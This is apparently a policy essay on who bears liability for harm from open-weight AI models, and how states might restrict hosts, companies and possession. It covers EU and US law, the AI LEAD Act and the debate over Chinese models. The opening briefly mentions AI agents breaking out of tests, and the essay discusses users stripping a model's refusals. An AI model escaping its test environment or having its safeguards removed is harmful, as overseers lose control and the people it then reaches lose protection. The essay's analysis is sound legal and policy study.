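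The renewed interest comes largely from incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, asks who should answer for harm that happens before a commercial release. The product liability directive fits those cases poorly because it covers products that somebody has put on the market or into service, and it compensates only natural persons. If an agent damaged a company's systems, the company would need another kind of claim.

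### The same accident in New York

If Peter and Nadia were in Buffalo, New York, Nadia could argue that the lab was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, or that the model was a defective product. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* rejects the idea that AI is exempt from liability under American law because it is software. But no statute or leading case settles how these rules apply to published weights.

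Nadia's main problem would be causation, because Quill and Peter both acted after the lab had finished its work. American courts often hold a defendant responsible despite another person's later act if that act was foreseeable. This favours Nadia, since any competent lab knows that people will remove a model's refusals.

New York's courts have been more protective of manufacturers. In a 1980 case, a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a teenage worker's hand went through it. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, even if it could have foreseen the change, because the machine was safe until somebody else altered it. In 1998 the same court allowed a claim for failure to warn, brought by a teenager who had lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer removed the guard. The court held that the manufacturer might have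 had a duty to warn people against using the grinder without the guard.

By analogy, the lab would probably defeat a claim about the model's design but might still have had to warn users about altered versions. It could easily put a warning on its download page, but Peter never visited that page, so the lab would argue that the warning would have made no difference. Nadia might do better in one of the states that give more weight to whether the manufacturer could foresee the modification.

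According to *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, these rules may perversely attach less legal risk to publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone, than to publishing its safety tests, which help outsiders check the model. A developer that publishes weights and gives up control can argue that it didn't cause later harm and couldn't have built safeguards that nobody can remove. If it also publishes its safety tests, it creates evidence that a plaintiff can use against it.

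In the United States, the pensioners would also face the economic loss doctrine, which generally bars negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses. They could still sue the swindler for fraud if they could find him.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal claim against AI developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or defects that made it unreasonably dangerous. Financial loss would count as harm, so the pensioners could bring such a claim.

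The bill has no exemption for open-source models or for people who act without a commercial purpose. It would protect a developer from strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness, for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". But a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The lab could have anticipated Quill's change, so this protection might not apply.

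For a claim about careless design, Nadia would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. She might propose removing dangerous material from the training data, which is harder to undo than a trained refusal, but this would be unrealistic for a fact as common as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. She might also argue that the lab should have kept the model on its own servers. The lab would reply that a hosted service is a different product, and the bill doesn't resolve that dispute.

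More surprisingly, the bill also covers home users, because its definition of "deployer" includes anyone who runs an AI system for personal use, such as Peter. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. If Peter had run an unmodified model from a foreign lab with no American assets, and had used it sensibly, he could still have to pay for harm caused by the lab's design error. The bill would let him seek repayment from the lab, but he would have the same trouble collecting as Nadia.

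This rule gives Nadia a defendant she can find, but it makes more sense for a company that chose a foreign model for its customers than for Peter. The company could examine the model and buy insurance. Peter could do little to judge whether a model's billions of numbers are safe. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, but that agent wouldn't have to pay the judgment.

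Congress hasn't acted on the bill since it was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, according to WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act*, though PolicyRisk lists two more senators who joined as sponsors in March 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, which is also when Durbin retires. Senators of both parties are also pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

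### Whether a free model deserves protection

Many people assume that a developer who gives a model away shouldn't have to pay for any resulting harm. Choi traces this assumption to charitable immunity, a doctrine under which charities did not have to compensate the people they injured. American courts largely abandoned the doctrine during the twentieth century, because a patient injured by a charity hospital needs compensation as much as any other injured patient.

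In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. At common law, a soup kitchen that serves contaminated stew can't defend itself by saying the stew was free. Legislatures have since given donors partial protection. A 1996 federal statute, for example, protects people who donate apparently wholesome food to non-profits, unless they act with gross negligence or intend harm.

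A similar rule for models would protect a lab that tested its weights and published them in good faith, but not one that ignored alarming results. The comparison with donated meals is imperfect because people can keep copying a model for decades, and a stranger can alter it and distribute it under another name.

Supporters of liability shields worry that jurors may wrongly decide that a safer design was possible. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, warns that AI companies might then be unable to buy liability insurance. The richest companies could pay claims themselves, but newer competitors might not survive. The blog considers whether these concerns could justify immunity by statute.

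Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, proposes a narrower shield. It would protect developers who publish details about their models when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. A doctor can check a model's answer against her training and usually has malpractice insurance. Peter has neither the training nor the insurance, so the same reasoning wouldn't justify immunity in Nadia's case. A complete shield for open-weight developers would leave Nadia with a claim against Peter and a theoretical one against Quill.

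Nobel and colleagues propose grading liability by what the developer releases. They would penalise the reckless release of dangerous weights or datasets, but protect developers who publish the information outsiders need to examine a model. Users could have a duty to investigate that grows with the risk. Peter might only have to read a warning, while a cleaning company that gave the model to its staff would have to find out where it came from. Cooley already advises businesses to check the history of third-party weights, particularly modified ones.

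This approach is better than full immunity because it doesn't reward a developer for knowing as little as possible about its own model. But it would be hard to apply, because judges would have to decide which releases were reckless. Even a weak claim could also ruin a volunteer who can't afford a lawyer. Nobel and colleagues also warn that American courts might treat weights or source code as protected speech. A statute could reduce the danger to volunteers by limiting the strictest duties to models above a capability threshold, much as the AI Act does.

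### No injury case so far

There appears to be no decided or pending case in which an injured person has sued the developer of an open-weight model over a copy run at home. Courts have heard copyright disputes over open-weight models. In June 2025, for example, a federal judge in California ruled for Meta in a suit over its use of books to train Llama. That ruling offers little guidance on who is responsible for what users do with the model.

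The injury cases involve hosted chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit over her son's suicide proceed against Character Technologies, whose companion chatbot he had used. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company has since settled and that courts have refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

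These cases would help Nadia argue that a chatbot can be a defective product. They would help less with causation, because the company in each case ran the model and could have intervened in the conversation. Open-weight models may have harmed people even though there are no cases about them. A family may not know which model a relative was using, and a lawyer who works for a share of the damages will prefer a defendant that has logs and plenty of money.

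### When a valid claim pays nothing

Liability is supposed to compensate injured people and to make developers more careful. It can fail at both when the responsible person is anonymous or poor. A developer who cares only about money will compare the cost of a precaution with:

*saving from the precaution = harm it prevents × share of that harm the developer would have to pay for*

Suppose better testing would cost the lab €1 million and prevent €4 million in injuries. Society would benefit, but if injured people can prove their claims and collect compensation for only a tenth of that harm, testing would save the lab only €400,000, less than it costs. Running the model locally tends to reduce the share of harm that is compensated, because nobody keeps central records and a stranger may have altered the model. A small company's limited assets reduce that share further.

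Quill's share is close to zero, so even a very strict law on liability would barely affect what Quill does. Gomes concedes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to be careful but that it does not address non-commercial misuse. The developer's pre-release duties have an advantage here, because a regulator can check them before anyone is hurt.

Insurance would help with some of this. A small developer with a policy could pay a judgment that would otherwise bankrupt it, and an insurer could charge less for a model that had passed tests run with its refusals removed. That pricing would give insurers a reason to find out which tests predict real injuries.

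But open weights are hard to insure. An insurer can require the company behind a hosted chatbot to fix or withdraw a faulty model, but copies of published weights will keep working, and one flaw may injure many people at once because every copy has it. Some insurers are already pulling back from covering AI in general. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The EU's product liability directive requires the Commission to report on the availability of insurance, but the first report isn't due until December 2030.

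Compensation for car accidents is a better model for someone like Nadia. EU countries require drivers to have insurance and also maintain a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers, so a hit-and-run victim doesn't have to wait until the police find the car. The EU's product liability directive allows member states to set up similar schemes for cases in which nobody is liable or the liable person can't pay, preferably without using public money.

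Without public money, the contributions would probably have to come from companies that sell AI services or release models commercially, because they are the ones a state can identify. They would object to paying for Quill's changes, and the objection would have some merit. Their customers would also bear some of the cost through higher prices. Such a fund could pay Nadia even if nobody learned who Quill was, but Quill would contribute nothing and would have no added reason to be careful.

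## Restricting hosts, companies and users instead

A state can try to reduce the use of a model even if the model has no provider. Quill, who stripped the warnings from a model and shared it by torrent, will never pay into a compensation fund or answer a regulator's letter. But the state can act against the companies that help people find, download or run Quill's version. It can also forbid businesses to use a model, or make it a crime to possess one.

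Whether these restrictions work depends on their aim. A state can probably end most business use of a model by forbidding it, because businesses have lawyers, auditors and known addresses. Casual misuse, such as a schoolboy's attempt to make fake nudes of a classmate, is harder to prevent, though many people will give up if the tool is hard to find. A state may be unable to stop a skilled attacker who already has the model file.

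### Who a ban would stop

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes and disagrees with, thinks a ban on published weights would be useless. He argues that people share the weights around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only "legitimate American companies and researchers" while bad actors abroad kept downloading. Anthropic's Dario Amodei takes much the same view of a ban on Chinese open models. His reason, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, is that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

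MacCarthy thinks a general ban on open models is a terrible idea and wants to outlaw only those that fail a safety assessment. He compares Peng's objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images, even though some people ignore those laws. He also doubts that criminals could easily get an outlawed model. They would need to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can reach all of these. The model would survive underground, alongside stolen credit cards and money laundering, but ordinary companies would avoid it.

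This is mostly right about Kimi K3, because hardly anyone owns enough chips to run it, but wrong about models that fit on a gaming graphics card, which a volunteer like Ana can send to strangers without Hugging Face. Even with Kimi K3, a cloud company can drop the model from its own catalogue but doesn't normally know what customers install on the machines they rent. MacCarthy says the real enforcement problem is with offshore facilities and customers that American law can't easily reach, and he hopes that cooperation with China will solve it.

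Peng leaves out the people between the law-abiding researcher and the determined criminal. Some of them would misuse a model if it took five minutes, but not if it took a weekend and risked prosecution. Britain's block on 53 pirate sites presumably reduced piracy by deterring casual users like these.

Stopping some of the people is worth more for some harms than for others. Each fake nude injures the person it depicts, so if a ban puts off 60 percent of the people who would make them, it prevents something like 60 percent of the harm. With an attack on a hospital network or the release of a virus, one success may be enough. Suppose that 20 people want to carry out such an attack with a model's help, and that each independently has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in a given year. Then:

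*chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent*

If a ban stops 12 of the 20, the chance becomes 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. The same 60 percent reduction in people cuts the risk by only about a third. The risk would probably fall even less than that, because the eight who remain are likely to be the most skilled.

### What happened when Civitai removed its models

Civitai is a website where people share models for generating images. Many are small add-ons that teach a general model to depict a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the Oxford researchers Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mainly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 percent of the models depicted women.

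In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. It had just lost its card processor, and it told users that the new rule was a condition of its talks with other payment companies. New laws against fake intimate images also contributed, but the immediate pressure came from payment companies, which had no legal duty to inspect models.

That July the news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. If Civitai had been hosting most of the 35,000, roughly one in seven had reappeared on a large public site within two months. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods and neither covered private archives. It suggests that the ban made most of these models harder to find, but that thousands were still easy to get.

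Nobody appears to have measured whether people made fewer fake images as a result. Someone who can't find the model they want can also train one, which the Oxford researchers found takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home graphics card. The ban would barely affect people who already know how to do this, though it might well have deterred a teenager who only knows how to download a model.

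Regulators can also pressure the next host. Australia's eSafety Commissioner announced in November 2025 that Hugging Face had changed its terms of service after a warning that Australians were using models from the site to make child abuse images. The new terms require uploaders to reduce the risk of such misuse. Hugging Face can't examine every model closely, but it can act on complaints and remove uploaders who ignore the rule.

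### Search engines and app stores

In September 2026, Australia published a draft power to order app distributors and search engines to remove tools for making fake nudes. Such an order would bind companies such as Apple or Google, so it could be enforced even if the tool's maker is anonymous or lives in a country that ignores Australian law. Britain's Ofcom can't act as directly, because a provider must first have breached a duty.

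The draft targets a market that depends heavily on large companies. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, analysed 85 "nudify" websites, which remove the clothes from people in photographs. Together the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of them, and 54 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Three such services withdrew from Australia in November 2025 after an official warning. They had been getting about 100,000 Australian visits a month, according to the eSafety Commissioner.

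So many people who want fake nudes use a website that runs the model for them. That helps the Australian approach, since a missing search result is most likely to stop casual users like these. Some of the 100,000 visits surely moved to other sites, though there seem to be no figures on how many.

The power would be much less effective against models on home computers. Most people install the programs that run models from a developer's website or a code-sharing site, and desktop computers don't require an app store's approval. iPhone users depend more on Apple's store, as Chinese users found when Apple removed Bitchat. Search engines can hide a page that offers a model, but forum members can still share the magnet link.

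Much would also depend on how the law defines the tools. General image models can produce fake nudes, and so can skilled users of ordinary photo-editing software. Search engines might have to hide much of the software that illustrators use if the definition covers anything that can make a fake nude, but if it covers only tools made for that purpose, sellers will describe their nudify apps as photo editors to avoid the law.

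Congress has also restricted app stores and hosting companies, though for a different reason. A 2024 statute forbade them to carry TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user, but placed no obligations or penalties on users. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025, and Apple and Google kept the app out of their American stores for almost four weeks. Congress could write a similar law about a named AI model, but unlike TikTok, which depends on its servers, a model that people had already downloaded would keep working.

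### The American debate over Chinese models

Restricting open weights became an urgent question in Washington in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, or training its own model on Fable's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned the same day that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Americans need a licence to supply controlled goods to foreign organisations on that list. Moonshot had already denied distillation. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that several researchers doubted the company had had time to distil Fable on the alleged scale.

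Industry reacted at once, and on 22 July nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump, arguing that a ban on Chinese open models would raise their costs and entrench a few large American suppliers. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive shared the industry letter on open weights, whose signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It had 25 signatories at first and 77 by the following Tuesday, including OpenAI and Google. They accepted that the government could act against unlawful distillation, but wanted narrow legal remedies. ComplexDiscovery points out that many of them also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies run open models, and investment firms back start-ups that can't afford the leading closed models.

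*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials were already considering measures short of a ban, including limits on government purchases, security warnings and regulatory pressure. By November, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a still milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped that embarrassment would discourage companies from using the models without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing.

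On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American phone companies kept buying that equipment despite a 2012 warning, because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think a model would be harder to remove, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose its origin.

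The report makes twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the models inside a product, and an American programme to build competitive open models. That programme may do more than the bans to change what companies use, since companies chose the Chinese models for their price and quality.

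Two other proposals go after government suppliers, as Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, explains. Together with the rest, they stood like this in late November:

| Measure | Whom it would restrict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions or Entity List designations over distillation | Chinese developers and the Americans who deal with them | Officials threatened them in July but had imposed none |
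| Public disclosure | Companies that use Chinese models | Officials were discussing it |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies, and firms that sell them software built on Chinese models | A House bill from 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department, for models from ten named Chinese companies and models derived from them | A proposal |
| The House chairmen's recommendations | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure | No legal force |
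| Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill | Anyone who imports Chinese AI into the United States | Congress had not passed it |

The measures governments adopted were narrower. Several states, including Texas and New York, banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025. In September 2026, three federal security agencies issued a joint advisory, which the House report cites. The federal government has not been entirely consistent. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

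### What a restriction on companies would change

Most companies covered by a ban on business use would probably obey it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes, for example, an Airbnb assistant that runs on a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen and handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb runs its Qwen models through US-based service providers. Regulators can find Airbnb, its lawyers would tell it to comply, and its providers could switch off the model if it didn't.

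It is much harder to know which companies a ban covers. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and a customer who bought Composer 2 might not have known. To address this, Section 1651 also covers models "substantially derived" from restricted ones, whether through further training, compression, merging or distillation. That definition includes a model that somebody has merely renamed. But no simple test shows how much of one model came from another, and distillation leaves no copied weights to compare.

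An inventory helps if suppliers fill it in honestly. Federal contractors have a strong reason to be honest, because a company that lies to win government money can owe triple damages. A small app maker that sells only to the public has less to fear, and may not know what its own supplier used.

Even perfect compliance would serve only some of the government's aims. It would reduce American dependence on companies that answer to Beijing and protect customers from any hidden flaw in a Chinese model, but it would do very little to stop attackers. The House report describes breaches at several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule about what Airbnb may install would not have hindered that attacker.

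It could also hurt the people defending against such attacks. Hugging Face couldn't analyse the July break-in with leading closed models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The model went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left Hugging Face. An exception for security research, like the one in the China FIREWALL Act, would preserve this use if companies didn't have to apply for it during a break-in.

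### Why export controls fit badly

The same episode shows how little the Entity List restricts a published model. Z.ai is another name for Zhipu, which the Commerce Department added to the list in January 2025. Hugging Face could still use Zhipu's GLM 5.2, because the list mainly restricts what Americans send to Zhipu, and Hugging Face was only using a model Zhipu had given away. The House report says that a newer Zhipu model is the most capable open model yet at cyberattacks, and that anyone can download it. Putting Moonshot on the list might make it harder for the company to get American chips for its next model, but it would not remove Kimi K3 from the computers of people who already have it.

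Sanctions would go further, since they can forbid all dealings between Americans and a company, but there may be few dealings to forbid. According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor kept a contract with one. A cautious lawyer might still tell clients to stop using Moonshot's models, on the theory that accepting its licence means dealing in its property.

American law also makes exceptions for published material, to protect free access to information. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains that export rules exclude widely disseminated software, and that sanctions law has a parallel exception for "informational materials". Federal judges relied on the sanctions exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and Congress had to pass a separate law four years later. The ordinary export rules therefore apply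 to a model whose weights are kept secret, but its developer can take it outside those rules by publishing it.

The Biden administration accepted this result. Its January 2025 framework would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Just Security argues that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective" and would reduce US influence. It prefers assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release. Khawam is slightly more hopeful and thinks export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Chips and large data centres are the obvious candidates, because a state can count them and they can't be copied the way weights can.

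Controls on closed models may even help open ones. The day after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. Z.ai must have prepared the release earlier, but the order gave it a strong selling point.

The Commerce Department can also restrict foreign technology that endangers national security. Its action against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky suggests what a ban on a model might look like. In June 2024 the department barred Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States and, starting that September, from updating it. People who already had the program could keep using it without penalty. Antivirus software is soon worthless without updates, so most customers had to replace it, but a model would lose its value much more slowly.

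### Making possession a crime

Criminal law can bind the person who holds a model file. The Crime and Policing Bill, which Britain's government introduced in February 2025, included such an offence. It covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. Like other new offences, it applies only to conduct after it takes effect, so it can't punish someone who deleted such a model before then.

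The words "made or adapted" keep the offence narrow. It excludes a general image model such as Stable Diffusion, even though someone could misuse it, but covers a version that a user has retrained on abuse images. The offence applies regardless of who the provider is or whether the file came from a website or a torrent. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images is weaker here, because it doesn't cover someone who uses a system privately at home.

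Hawley's bill is a possession-style law with no such limit. It would forbid importing AI technology developed in China, and a download from a Chinese developer would plausibly count as an import. Its penalties come from export control law, under which a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A student who downloaded Qwen to summarise lecture notes would be breaking the same law as a company that built a business on it. Prosecutors would presumably leave the student alone, but criminalising a common and mostly harmless activity gives them a great deal of discretion.

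Either law would be difficult to enforce against a careful person, because running a model at home does not alert the police. The known cases began when the offender dealt with somebody else. In England, Hugh Nelson used AI to make abuse images from photographs of real children, and sold them. The police became aware of him after he offered his services to an undercover officer in a chat room. A court sentenced him in October 2024 to 18 years for this and other offences. In Wisconsin, prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children. The investigation started after Instagram reported him for allegedly sending such images to a 15-year-old boy.

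Anderegg ran his model locally, so no AI company could have noticed what he did with it. A messaging company noticed and reported him because it monitored what passed through its server. If he had used Briar, which has no central server, there would have been no such report.

A possession offence is still useful after an arrest. Police who search a computer for abuse images may find only the model that made them, and without the offence they might have nothing to charge the suspect with. The offence also gives hosts and forum moderators a clear reason to delete such models. It may deter people who would not otherwise think it a crime to keep a downloaded file, at least while they expect prosecutions, as Sweden's file-sharers briefly did.

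To find careful users, a state would have to inspect home computers in general, perhaps through software that checks every file. Some people might accept this for models made to abuse children, but it would be far too intrusive for models restricted only because a Chinese company trained them.

### How far the First Amendment protects weights

American law limits possession offences more than British law does. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that the state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. It later allowed bans on possessing abuse images of real children, because making them injures a child. Anderegg's images allegedly showed children who didn't exist, and for that reason a federal judge dismissed the possession charge in February 2025 but left the production and distribution charges in place. The government appealed. If private possession of such images can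 be protected, a ban on possessing a general-purpose model would be hard to defend in court.

Restrictions on distribution also raise the question of whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they mostly are not. Programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine, and nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what the author thinks. The argument is strong, but researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and a court could give that some importance.

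Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. Yet they classify a restriction on releasing open models as a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before publication. Courts treat such rules with great suspicion. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a release normally includes code and documentation, and people use the model to produce text.

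Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the law is unclear and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections whichever way the courts decide. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, and either grant a licence or go to court to justify refusing it. A licensing office for AI models could work similarly. Speed would matter to developers because a model may be obsolete after waiting a year for approval.

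The government would have an easier case against hosts that carry a dangerous model than against everyone who discusses it. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order forbidding a website to post it or knowingly link to it. The judges reasoned that the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. The order bound that website, and copies of the program remained easy to find elsewhere.

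### A decision in Beijing

All the American measures apply to Chinese weights that are already public, but China can act before release. Uren reported in July that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on new open models, and the House report also mentions possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced ones. China has so far encouraged open releases to win foreign users. Uren suspects this will change as the models become more dangerous, because a government that controls so much else is unlikely to stay comfortable giving everyone hacking tools.

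Moonshot might ignore an order from Washington or Brussels, but it can't ignore one from Beijing because it has offices and staff in China. If Beijing ordered it to keep its next model closed, American start-ups would lose the cheap successor to Kimi K3 that they had asked their own government not to take away. Ana could keep seeding Kimi K3, but she would have no newer model to share unless someone leaked Moonshot's or a developer in another country published a rival.
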